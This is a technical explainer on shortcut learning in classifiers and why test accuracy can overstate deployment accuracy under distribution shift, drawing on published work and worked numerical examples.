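# How shortcuts combine in classifiers, and what test accuracy says about accuracy in deployment

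## What shortcuts are and what test accuracy measures

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or diseased or healthy for a chest X-ray. Developers train it on labelled examples and then test it on examples they held out. Shortcut learning happens when the classifier scores well by relying on a cue that is correlated with the label in those examples but doesn't determine it. The classifier will then score about as well on more data of the same kind, but its score may fall sharply on other kinds of data.

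*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (slides, He 2022) gives a minimal example of the problem, a training set of six film reviews. The three positive reviews all end in an exclamation mark ("Definitely worth the watch!") and the three negative ones do not ("Boring as hell."). A rule that predicts "positive" when the text ends in an exclamation mark fits these data as well as one that predicts "positive" when the writer recommends the film. The two rules disagree only on reviews such as "Complete waste of two hours of my time!", and the training set contains none.

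The exclamation mark is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training and test data but not reliably in deployment. The writer's recommendation is the core feature, the evidence that defines the label and stays predictive when conditions change. Test accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data, while deployment accuracy is accuracy on the inputs the classifier receives in use. The two can differ under distribution shift, when inputs and labels occur together at different rates in deployment than in the training and test data. For example, a developer might train a classifier on a fan site, where exclamation marks go with praise, and deploy it on a complaints page, where they go with anger. Deployment data often lack labels, so researchers usually test on out-of-distribution (OOD) data as a stand-in, meaning data from a different source than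 the training data.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) introduced "shortcut" as a common term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, to cover failures that others had studied as dataset bias or as the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to solve problems but relied on its handler's involuntary cues. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. When one classifier relies on several cues, it is more convenient to call each cue a shortcut.

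### Why held-out data cannot expose a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task with at least three rules, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. All three rules score well on held-out images of the same kind, so test accuracy can't show which one the network learned. It had learned position, and its accuracy fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and shape.

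A random split assigns examples to the training and test sets without regard to content, so any cue appears in both at the same rate, apart from sampling noise. MultiNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, is an example. In this task the classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) marked the examples that contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". These words predict contradiction about equally well in both sets. By the counts in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023), contradictions make up 76.1% of the marked examples in the training set and 76.6% in the test set.

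Collecting more data by the same biased process does not reduce the bias. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) derives this from a simple model of biased collection. Suppose that a word carries no information about a two-way label in an unbiased source. Whenever a collector draws an example with the word and the label 0, they discard it with probability *r* and draw again. In the resulting dataset, the probability of label 1 given the word is 1/(2 − *r*). This is 0.5 when *r* is 0, two thirds when *r* is 0.5, and approaches 1 as *r* does. More examples reduce the random variation around that value without changing it, so a test set ten times the size measures the same skewed quantity more precisely.

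### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Test accuracy is an average, so it can be high even when a classifier does badly on one part of the data. If we merge entailment and neutral into a single label, we can arrange the 206,175 training examples of MultiNLI in a two-by-two table.

| | Negation word present | No negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 11,158 | 57,498 |
| Entailment or neutral | 3,513 | 134,006 |

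Each cell is a group, the inputs that share a label and a value of the cue. The crude rule "contradiction if a negation word occurs, otherwise not" is right on the 11,158 examples at top left and the 134,006 at bottom right, or 70.4% of the total. Always answering "not a contradiction" would be right on 66.7%, so the cue is weak on its own. The other 61,011 examples form the shortcut's flip group, the inputs on which it points to the wrong label. With several shortcuts, every subset of them has a flip group, the inputs on which the shortcuts in that subset point to the wrong label and the rest point to the right one.

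Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over a stated set of groups. Sagawa and colleagues computed it for MultiNLI over six groups, formed by combining each of the three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word. BERT, a language model, reached 82.5% test accuracy after standard training, which minimises the average training loss, but 65.7% on its worst group. Image classifiers had wider gaps. On Waterbirds, a dataset that combines bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, test accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark and the shortcut was gender, they were 94.8% and 41.1%. A small group has little effect on average accuracy. In MultiNLI, the worst group for standard models tends to be neutral examples with a negation word, according to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across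 Groups* (2020), and these make up about 1% of the training data.

Accuracy is the sum over groups of *w* × *a*, where *w* is the share of inputs in a group and *a* is the accuracy on that group. For test accuracy, the shares come from the training source, and for deployment accuracy, they come from wherever the classifier is used. Suppose a review classifier is right on 98% of the reviews whose punctuation agrees with the verdict and on 40% of the rest. Its accuracy is 95.1% on a site where 95% of reviews agree, and 74.8% on a site where 60% do.

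If only the groups' shares of the data change, deployment accuracy can be anywhere between the worst-group and best-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound, but only if the data within each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested a moderate change in the mix of bird species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and most of the existing methods in the comparison lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy.

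### Four kinds of shortcut, and how they overlap

Four terms for shortcuts look like a classification and are not one.

A lexical shortcut is a word, a phrase or an overlap in wording that predicts the label without determining it. In SNLI, an older inference dataset whose premises are photo captions, the word "cat" predicts contradiction. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that this is probably because many of the photos show dogs.

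A distributional shortcut arises from a dataset's class frequencies, its sources, or its use of common words. Gardner and colleagues found that "for" and "to" have the strongest statistical association with the neutral label in SNLI. A likely reason is that people asked to write a neutral sentence often added a purpose, as in dogs running "to catch a stick".

A complexity shortcut is reliance on a cue because it is simpler to learn than the core feature. In an experiment with coloured digits in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the network learned the colour rapidly at the start of training, and the digit became dominant only later. Complexity here refers to the rule being learned. The length of an input can also be a cue, but that is a property of the input rather than the rule. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the SNLI hypotheses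 with 12 or more tokens (roughly, words) are neutral.

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a cue and the label that can change without the label's meaning changing. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, imagines restaurant reviews in which reviewers tend to praise pizza and criticize sushi. The probability that a pizza review is positive is (1 + α)/2, where α ranges from −1 to 1 and represents the reviewers' taste. "Positive" means the same thing whatever their taste, but the probability is 80% at α = 0.6 and 20% among reviewers with the opposite taste, at α = −0.6.

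These terms describe different aspects of a cue. "Lexical" refers to where the cue lies in the input, "distributional" to how it entered the data, "complexity" to why the learner prefers it, and "spurious" to how it relates to the label. One cue can fit all four terms, as the word "not" does in sentence-pair inference.

It is a word, so the cue is lexical. Its tie to contradiction owes much to the way people wrote the data. Gururangan and colleagues describe how crowd workers received a premise and had to write a sentence that was definitely false of it, and a quick way to do so is to negate something. Given a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". That makes the cue distributional. Spotting one word is also easier than comparing the meanings of two sentences, which makes it a candidate for a complexity shortcut. And the link can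 break while contradiction keeps its meaning: in an example from He's slides, "The bird is not green" follows from "The bird is red". (The MultiNLI counts in the table leave "not" out, since Sagawa and colleagues tracked only four other negation words.)

Published lists often keep to one of these questions. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, review models that mostly have fewer than a billion parameters and name four biases:

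- lexical bias, from function words, numbers and negation words;
- overlap bias, from wording that two texts share, such as a question and a passage;
- position bias, for instance when the answer always sits in the same sentence of the passage;
- style bias, from a manner of writing that is independent of the meaning.

All of these describe where the cue lies. Du and colleagues treat skewed data collection and models' tendency to learn simple features separately from this list, as origins of shortcuts. This makes the list tidier, but a developer who knows only that a classifier has a lexical bias can't tell whether data from another source would fix it.

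### The dispute over "spurious"

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, which arises by chance or because a third factor drives both variables. Machine learning researchers rarely use the term this way. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) classified 287 papers by their reasons for calling a correlation spurious, and a paper could fall into more than one category. Only 12 papers (4%) used the causal sense. The most common reason was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data (126 papers, 44%), followed by irrelevance to the task (104), social or ethical harm (80) and the fact that a human would not use the cue (53).

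Two variables can have a stable link even though neither causes the other. Bell and Wang give the example of tidal range and the brightness of the night. The moon's phase drives both, so anyone could use one to predict the other.

Gardner and colleagues take the strictest position, arguing that every correlation between a single word and a label in a language understanding task is spurious. This includes the correlation between "amazing" and praise, because negation or sarcasm can reverse it. Eisenstein objects that this treats "pizza" and "amazing" alike, although it is much easier to imagine a reviewer who dislikes pizza than one who uses "amazing" as an insult. He also shows that the statistical and causal tests can disagree in both directions. "Pizza" can predict the label without affecting it. And if half the sentences of each sentiment contain a negation, neither the negation nor the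 adjective predicts the label by itself, although changing either one flips it. He concludes that deciding which correlations threaten a classifier requires knowledge of the subject.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes another difficulty with the strict position. Suppose the training phrases are "very good" and "not bad", labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good", labelled negative. Every word occurs equally often with each label, but a model can still memorise the word pairs, and will then misjudge "not very good". Balancing the pairs moves the problem to longer combinations, and balancing every combination leaves nothing to learn from the data.

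Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, deal with "not" by separating two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a feature would change an example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that label to the first example's. The title "Titanic" in a film review is low on both, and a classifier should ignore it. The word "not" is high on necessity and low on sufficiency, and a classifier should use it together with the rest of the sentence. They define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency, so "not" counts as spurious even though the classifier needs it. The shortcut is to infer the label from "not" alone, while the core feature includes "not" along with other words.

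For accuracy in deployment, the non-general sense is the one that matters. A non-causal cue doesn't reduce accuracy where its link to the label persists, even if it is unwanted for other reasons. But no correlation holds in every possible setting, and Bell and Wang observe that researchers rarely specify the settings they have in mind. Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on where the classifier will be used. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds tending to appear near water, from those that exist only in the sample, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. This distinction helps predict whether a cue will remain reliable, because correlations that exist only in the sample are much less likely to hold in new data.

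Papers also disagree about perfect correlations. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label and can occur with several labels. *Navigating Shortcuts* objects that even a correlation of one can be spurious. The objection matters in practice because if every positive review and no negative one ended in an exclamation mark, the flip group would be empty in the test data too, and nobody could measure accuracy on it.

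### How shortcuts coexist

Two shortcuts may carry the same information or independent information. Suppose that each of two cues points to the wrong label on 20% of reviews. If one cue is a copy of the other, both are wrong on 20% of reviews and both are right on 80%. If one cue's failures do not depend on the other's, both are wrong on only 4% of reviews and exactly one is wrong on 32%, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than either cue alone. The flip groups are therefore very different in the two cases, even though each cue's accuracy is the same.

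Conditional mutual information, I(Y; B₂ | B₁), can distinguish a copied cue from an independent one. It measures how much the second cue, B₂, reveals about the label Y once the first, B₁, is known. It is zero for a copy and positive for an imperfect cue that fails independently of the first. *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) proposes a different quantity, unique information, to compare a spurious feature with the core features. Unique information is zero exactly when the core features are at least as useful as the spurious one for any decision about the label. It suits that comparison, but it would not distinguish copies from independent cues of equal strength, because it would be zero for both.

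Shortcuts can also compete during training, whatever information they carry. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) tested networks on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. The networks never represented both equally. In AlexNet, an early image network, colour could be recovered almost perfectly after training, while shape was harder to recover from some layers than before training. *MiMu* (2025) describes a milder effect. When the training images contained several shortcuts, reliance on the background fell, and performance lay between the results for the individual shortcuts. Counting can distinguish copies from independent cues before training, but the outcome of competition also depends on the training run. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning* attributes the balance between shortcut and core features partly to noise in the data and partly to noise in the optimisation.

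## Theory: why learners prefer simple cues

Developers usually train a classifier by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest. For a two-way label, the usual loss is the logistic loss, or cross-entropy, log(1 + e^−*m*), where *m* is the margin, a score that is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence in the correct label. Each example's effect on the weights is scaled by 1/(1 + e^*m*), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. Examples that the classifier already gets right with confidence therefore have little effect on what it learns next.

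### How an easy cue starves the core feature

Suppose punctuation agrees with the verdict in 95 of 100 film reviews, and the other 5 form the flip group. At the start, each review pulls with a strength of 0.5, for a total of 50. An exclamation mark looks the same in every review, so the pulls towards using it add up. A recommendation can take many forms, so the pulls towards recognising it are spread over many weights, and reliance on punctuation grows first.

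The weight on punctuation stops growing when punctuation gives a margin of about 3 on the 95 reviews and −3 on the other 5. Each of the 95 then pulls with a strength of 0.05 and each of the 5 with 0.95, so the two groups balance at about 4.75. All 100 reviews still pull towards the core feature, but their combined strength is 9.5, or 19% of what it was. If the flip group is 1% of the data, only 4% is left. The classifier can also reduce the remaining loss by memorising the few reviews in the flip group, which doesn't help with new reviews.

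Researchers call this gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for cases where the most frequent features reduce the gradient for rarer ones and so slow down their learning. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives an example in which a very small change in the data determines which features a network uses. The researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to classify points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network used both coordinates. After the points were shifted slightly so that a line could separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, several kinds of regularisation, another optimiser and another architecture all failed to change this.

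### When the core feature alone would suffice

Two explanations for shortcuts were common before 2020. Either the core feature predicts the label imperfectly, so the shortcut adds useful information, or the core feature is harder to learn. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studied tasks designed so that neither explanation applies. The core feature predicts the label perfectly, a linear classifier can use it, and the shortcut is sometimes wrong. Linear classifiers still relied on the shortcut, for two reasons called geometric skew and statistical skew.

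Geometric skew comes from the hardest examples. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent tends towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Hard examples require large weights on the core feature. Nagarajan and colleagues found that in handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), the required weights grow with the number of examples, probably because a larger sample contains more of the rare, hard ones. The flip group is small, so it usually needs smaller weights than the whole dataset.

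A small example shows why this matters. Let the core value of a review measure how clearly it recommends the film, and let the shortcut have a value of 1 when it agrees with the verdict and −1 when it doesn't. Suppose that the hardest review outside the flip group has a core value of 0.5 and the hardest one inside it has a core value of 5. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 2 to reach a margin of 1 on every review. A classifier with a weight of 0.4 on the core feature and 0.8 on the shortcut also gets there:

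- outside the flip group, the hardest review has a margin of 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 1;
- inside it, the hardest review has a margin of 0.4 × 5 − 0.8 = 1.2.

The combined size of these weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) is 0.89 instead of 2, so this is the max-margin solution. It classifies all the training reviews correctly, but it will misclassify any new review whose punctuation points the wrong way and whose core value is below 2.

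Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let *r* be the size of the core weights needed for the flip group alone, divided by the size needed for all the data. When the shortcut takes the values 1 and −1, its weight lies between 1 − 2√*r* and 1/*r* − 1. In the example, *r* is 0.1, so the weight must be at least 0.37. When *r* is 1, the upper limit is 0 and the classifier does not use the shortcut.

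Statistical skew comes from how often the shortcut is right and from the limited length of training. In a simple example, the core feature and the shortcut are each 1 or −1. The core feature always matches the label, and the shortcut matches it with probability *p*. The max-margin solution gives the shortcut no weight, but gradient descent approaches that solution extremely slowly. The first step moves the shortcut's weight 2*p* − 1 times as far as the core feature's, or 0.8 times as far when *p* is 0.9. Later steps could correct this, but by then the classifier is right on every example and the gradients are tiny.

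The proof uses the exponential loss, e^−*m*, which behaves much like the logistic loss. With *p* = 0.9, the shortcut's weight settles near 1.1, while the core weight grows only with the logarithm of training time. If time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the shortcut's weight is a tenth of the core weight at a time of about 100,000 and a twentieth at about 6 billion. The remaining shortcut weight changes no answers as long as both features keep their training values, but it causes errors when the shortcut is stronger in deployment or the core evidence is weaker.

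To test statistical skew separately, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one in which the shortcut agreed with the label and one in which it didn't. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until there were 10 for every disagreeing copy. Duplicates don't change which examples are hardest, so they add no geometric skew. Neural networks trained on the duplicated data were still more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut than networks trained on the balanced copies, for both digits and photographs.

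### What "simple" means

Nagarajan and colleagues show that a classifier can give weight to a shortcut that is no simpler than the core feature. When the shortcut is simpler, the classifier can give it much more weight, but researchers measure simplicity in different ways.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs if the classifier sees only that feature. A feature with all positives on one side of a threshold needs one piece, while a feature whose values fall into alternating bands of positives and negatives needs several. The researchers trained networks on datasets with one simple feature and several complex ones, then scrambled some of the features and measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Scrambling the simple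 feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, or chance, while scrambling all the complex features left it at 1.0. The networks had ignored the complex features, and adding more of them made no difference.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations rely on partly artificial data because features had no general definition. They give a definition and show that networks with one hidden layer have a simplicity bias.

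*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) measures the simplicity of a network's whole input-output function rather than of a single cue. A function is simple if it has a short description. A network with random weights computes a given function with probability at most 2^(−*aK* + *b*), where *K* is the function's estimated complexity and *a* and *b* are constants. If *a* is 1, ten more units of complexity lower this upper bound about a thousandfold. The bias toward simple functions weakens in deep networks with certain activation functions and very large initial weights, but developers rarely use such settings.

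*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes two properties of a cue that the word "simple" can conflate. Predictivity is how well the cue predicts the label, and availability is how easily the learner can extract it from the input. Experiments that varied the two independently showed that a network can rely on the more available cue even when it is less predictive. The paper also proves that this bias is inevitable in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), but not in a linear network.

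A cue's availability can change while the rule for using it stays the same. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) placed a patch in the corner of digit images and enlarged it from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. The rule "patch or no patch" was equally simple at every size, but larger patches made the shortcut more available. Availability also depends on what the network learned earlier. On photographs of cats and dogs in which fur colour was the shortcut, a network trained from scratch came to depend on colour, while a network already trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes cats and dogs, depended more on the animal.

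### Shortcuts and the neural tangent kernel

Lim and colleagues measure availability with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output that a very wide network learns independently of each other, at speeds proportional to their eigenvalues. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, its error will have fallen to 1% of its initial value when the other's is still at 63%.

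Lim and colleagues prove that, in linear networks trained on Gaussian clusters, the directions of larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network first learns the shortcuts that dominate the data. These shortcuts also keep more influence after training. When the cluster centres are at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight of a cluster's direction is π/(*V* + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data and *V* is the average variance within clusters. If *V* is 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. If *V* is 0.001, both weights are close to 1. The lasting imbalance therefore requires both scatter within clusters and unequal cluster sizes. Lim and colleagues call it risky to assume very tight clusters, as *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* did, so that paper's exemption of linear networks may not extend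 to more scattered data.

They also tested whether large margins cause the preference for the shortcut. One existing remedy penalises large outputs, but with a strong penalty, a linear network reaches the same balance of weights as one trained on squared error, and that balance still favours the shortcut.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels. This evidence is weaker than the proofs, partly because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, which makes the comparison partly circular. On Waterbirds with cross-entropy loss, the average gap in availability was 0.015, smaller than the reported spread of 0.045 over five runs.

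A developer who screens for shortcuts by measuring availability can also miss the most important one when there are several. Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a network from scratch. The network first labelled everything a landbird, a shortcut based on class frequency that is correct for 78% of the training data. Later it used the background, which is correct for 95%. The background's availability stayed below that of the true label throughout training, yet the final predictions matched the background more closely than the true label.

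### A shortcut that suppresses the core feature

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows the competition throughout training. Each input is a list of *d* values, all 1 or −1. The label is positive when the first two values differ (the "exclusive or", XOR), so neither value alone predicts the label. The third value is the shortcut, which matches the label except in a flip group, which makes up a fraction λ of inputs. The remaining values are noise.

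The network has two layers of weights and ReLU units. Early in training, its sensitivity to both features grows exponentially, but its sensitivity to the shortcut starts out larger by a factor of roughly √*d*, where *d* is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, that factor is about 100. At this stage, the shortcut does not slow learning of the core feature. Once the shortcut produces large margins, the gradient for the core feature shrinks exponentially, and the network's sensitivity to that feature almost stops growing.

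As *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut is right and 0% in the flip group. The network would learn XOR from the same amount of data if the shortcut were absent. Test accuracy is then about 1 − λ, so a network with 99% test accuracy could be wrong on nearly every input in a setting where the shortcut is reversed.

The theorem requires an extreme correlation, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log *d*. If λ stays constant, the shortcut's margin should level off near log((1 − λ)/λ), the same balance as in the film reviews, and the core feature still receives some gradient. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, the network eventually learned XOR but never lost the shortcut. Separate groups of neurons carried the two features. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof for this case covers only a single idealised neuron.

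### Noise in the data and in training

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* studies how randomness affects the competition between the core feature and the shortcut. It models each training example as a player that can push the network towards either feature, and whose payoff is the resulting drop in its own loss. More successful strategies spread, and examples occasionally switch at random. In the long run, all examples adopt the shortcut strategy if each training step uses the full dataset, and the core strategy if each step uses a small random batch. The paper also links noise in the data to a stronger shortcut bias.

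These results assume squared-error loss and one core feature and one shortcut, with separate subnetworks for the two already present early in training. The paper also describes its model of batches as approximate. In its test on coloured digits, colour accounted for 25% of the variance in the images and digit class for 17%, which helps explain why the network learned colour first. Test accuracy was 98.06% with batches of 128 and 97.10% with the full dataset. That difference is small, and it is weak evidence about accuracy on the flip group, because colour agreed with the label at the usual rate in the test set. Plots of the gradients are more direct evidence, because they show the images separated by digit after small-batch training and by colour after full-batch training.

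LaBonte and Muthukumar also train in batches, but in their model the shortcut dominates. Both results can hold because the XOR proof requires very large batches, which contain little noise, and doesn't assume that a core subnetwork already exists.

| Work | What gives the shortcut its advantage | Where the result holds |
|---|---|---|
| Nagarajan and colleagues | Hard examples and frequency, without greater simplicity | Proof for linear classifiers; experiments with deeper networks |
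| *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* | Fewer straight pieces | Experiments with several architectures on constructed data |
| *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* | Higher availability | Proof for one hidden layer; experiments with image models |
| Lim and colleagues | Larger clusters | Proof for linear networks; experiments with deeper networks |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | A linear rule against a product of two inputs | Proof for two-layer networks with a vanishing flip group |
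| *Deciphering Shortcut Learning* | More variance in the inputs | Proof for an idealised game between two subnetworks |

None of these proofs covers a deep network trained on ordinary data. The evidence that such networks prefer simple cues comes from experiments, including those with planted shortcuts.

### Changing the training objective

The classifiers discussed so far are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of a label given the input. A generative classifier learns how probable the input is under each label, then combines this with how common each label is to pick the most probable label. It has to model the whole input, so it can't learn just one convenient cue.

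*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared the two kinds of classifier on five datasets, training every model from scratch. The datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA, tissue slides from several hospitals (Camelyon17), satellite images (FMoW) and online comments labelled for toxicity (CivilComments). In the table, "Shifted" means OOD accuracy for Camelyon17, worst-group accuracy on OOD data for FMoW, and worst-group accuracy for the other three.

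| Dataset | Standard training: test | Standard training: shifted | Generative: test | Generative: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better under shift on all five datasets, but "avoid" in the paper's title is too strong. Their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 17 points below their test accuracy. On CelebA, a discriminative method that balances the classes reached 68.9%, almost the same as the generative result. On CivilComments, the generative classifier had higher worst-group accuracy but 11 points lower test accuracy, so a developer choosing by test accuracy would have picked the model with the lower worst-group accuracy.

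Another experiment, on CivilComments, supports the view that the training objective matters. With the same architecture and number of parameters, a model trained to predict the label reached 35.7% worst-group accuracy, while one trained to generate the text given the label reached 61.4%. Training the label predictor to also model the text, without conditioning on the label, gave 35.4%. Consistent with gradient starvation, the gradient from examples outside the flip group quickly vanished in the discriminative model but rose slightly during training in the generative model.

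Generative training isn't always better, though. Li and colleagues compared two linear methods on artificial data with a shortcut that was right 90% of the time. When the core feature varied little within each class (a standard deviation of 0.15), the generative method gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples, while logistic regression, the discriminative method, needed thousands. When they raised the standard deviation to 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on the test data and the flip group. Li and colleagues infer that generative classifiers give the most weight to the features that vary least within a class, which helps only if the core feature is one of them.

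## Theory: how several shortcuts add up in one decision

Most of the proofs so far involve one shortcut and one core feature. Real inputs contain several shortcuts, and a classifier has to combine them with the core feature into a single decision. If these cues fail independently, the best way to combine them is a weighted sum. We can then calculate which inputs the classifier will get wrong.

### From reliability to weight

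Suppose half of all film reviews are positive and a cue points to the true label with probability *r*. When the cue points to "positive", it multiplies the odds that the review is positive by *r*/(1 − *r*). This factor is 4 for a cue that is right 80% of the time and 9 for one that is right 90% of the time. If several cues are independent given the label (among reviews with the same label, one cue fails equally often whether or not another does), their factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each cue adds log(*r*/(1 − *r*)) to the log-odds of "positive" when it points to "positive" and subtracts the same amount when it points to "negative".

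The classifier with the fewest errors adds up the weights of the cues pointing to each label and picks the label with the larger total. It is therefore right exactly when the cues pointing to the true label together outweigh the rest. A cue's weight, also called its salience, is 0 at 50% reliability, 0.41 at 60%, 1.39 at 80%, 2.20 at 90% and 2.94 at 95%.

The rule is older than research on shortcuts. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits it to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that a group of independent experts decides best when each vote is weighted by the log-odds that the expert is right. The rule is also known as naive Bayes.

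Logistic regression finds these weights from labelled data. It fits a weighted sum of the cues by minimising the average logistic loss, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. The model can match them here because the true log-odds are also a weighted sum of the cues.

If one label is more common than the other, its log-odds are also part of the sum. For example, if 80% of film reviews were positive, the log-odds would add 1.39 in favour of "positive" on every review, as much as a cue that is right 80% of the time.

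### A worked example

Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time and two independent shortcuts are each right 80% of the time. The core feature's weight of 2.20 is greater than either shortcut's 1.39, but less than the shortcuts' combined weight of 2.77. Any two of the three cues therefore outweigh the third.

When both shortcuts point to the true label, the classifier is always right, even if the core feature is misleading. When exactly one does, the shortcuts cancel and the core feature decides, so accuracy is 90%. When both point to the wrong label, accuracy is 0%. Test accuracy is the average over these groups:

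0.64 × 100% + 0.32 × 90% + 0.04 × 0% = 92.8%.

The core feature alone would give 90% accuracy, so the shortcuts add 2.8 points. In the next table, only the shortcuts' reliability changes, while the classifier and the core feature's reliability stay the same.

| Shortcuts in deployment | Neither wrong | One wrong | Both wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the test data | 64% | 32% | 4% | 92.8% |
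| One becomes random (right 50%) | 40% | 50% | 10% | 85.0% |
| Both become random | 25% | 50% | 25% | 70.0% |
| One reverses (right 20%) | 16% | 68% | 16% | 77.2% |
| Both reverse | 4% | 32% | 64% | 32.8% |

When one shortcut stops predicting the label, accuracy falls by 7.8 points. When both stop, it falls by 22.8 points, more than the 15.6 that two separate drops would add up to. Although the shortcuts' weights add, the share of inputs on which both shortcuts fail is the product of their failure rates. That share rises from 4% to 10% when one shortcut stops predicting the label, and to 25% when both do.

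Accuracy can also change while each shortcut stays right on 80% of inputs. It drops to 80.0% if the two begin to fail on the same 20%, and rises to 96.0% if they never fail together. A developer who monitored each shortcut's reliability separately would miss both changes.

The classifier's confidence doesn't reveal the drop in accuracy either. When the two shortcuts agree with each other but not with the core feature, the log-odds of the shortcuts' label are 0.58, or a probability of 64%. This matches the classifier's accuracy on such inputs in the test data, where they make up 10% of the total. If both shortcuts reverse, they make up 58% of the total, and the classifier still assigns its label a probability of 64% but is right on fewer than 1% of them.

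### Shortcuts that overlap

Now suppose the second shortcut is a copy of the first, so the pair should get the weight of a single cue. Logistic regression that starts from equal weights gives each copy 0.69, for a total of 1.39. The core feature outweighs the pair and determines every prediction, so accuracy is 90% on the test data and in any deployment where the core feature stays as reliable. A naive Bayes classifier that estimated each cue's weight separately would count the same evidence twice. The pair would then outweigh the core feature, and accuracy on the test data would be only 80%.

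Most real pairs of shortcuts fall between independent shortcuts and exact copies. If two shortcuts are each right on 80% of inputs and both wrong on a share *b*, they are both right on a share 0.6 + *b*. When they agree, their combined weight is log((0.6 + *b*)/*b*), which exceeds the core feature's weight of 2.20 exactly when *b* is below 7.5%. Two independent shortcuts (*b* = 4%) can therefore outweigh the core feature, but two copies (*b* = 20%) can't.

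The classifier's behaviour changes abruptly at this threshold, while test accuracy hardly moves. When the shortcuts fail together on 7% of inputs, test accuracy is 90.4% and accuracy on those inputs is 0%. At 8%, test accuracy is 90.0% and accuracy on those inputs is 90%. Someone choosing between the two classifiers by test accuracy would pick the one that gets all of those inputs wrong.

### Early training and noiseless data

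The log-odds weights apply to a classifier that has finished training on data in which every cue sometimes fails. Under other conditions the weights differ, but the classifier still adds them.

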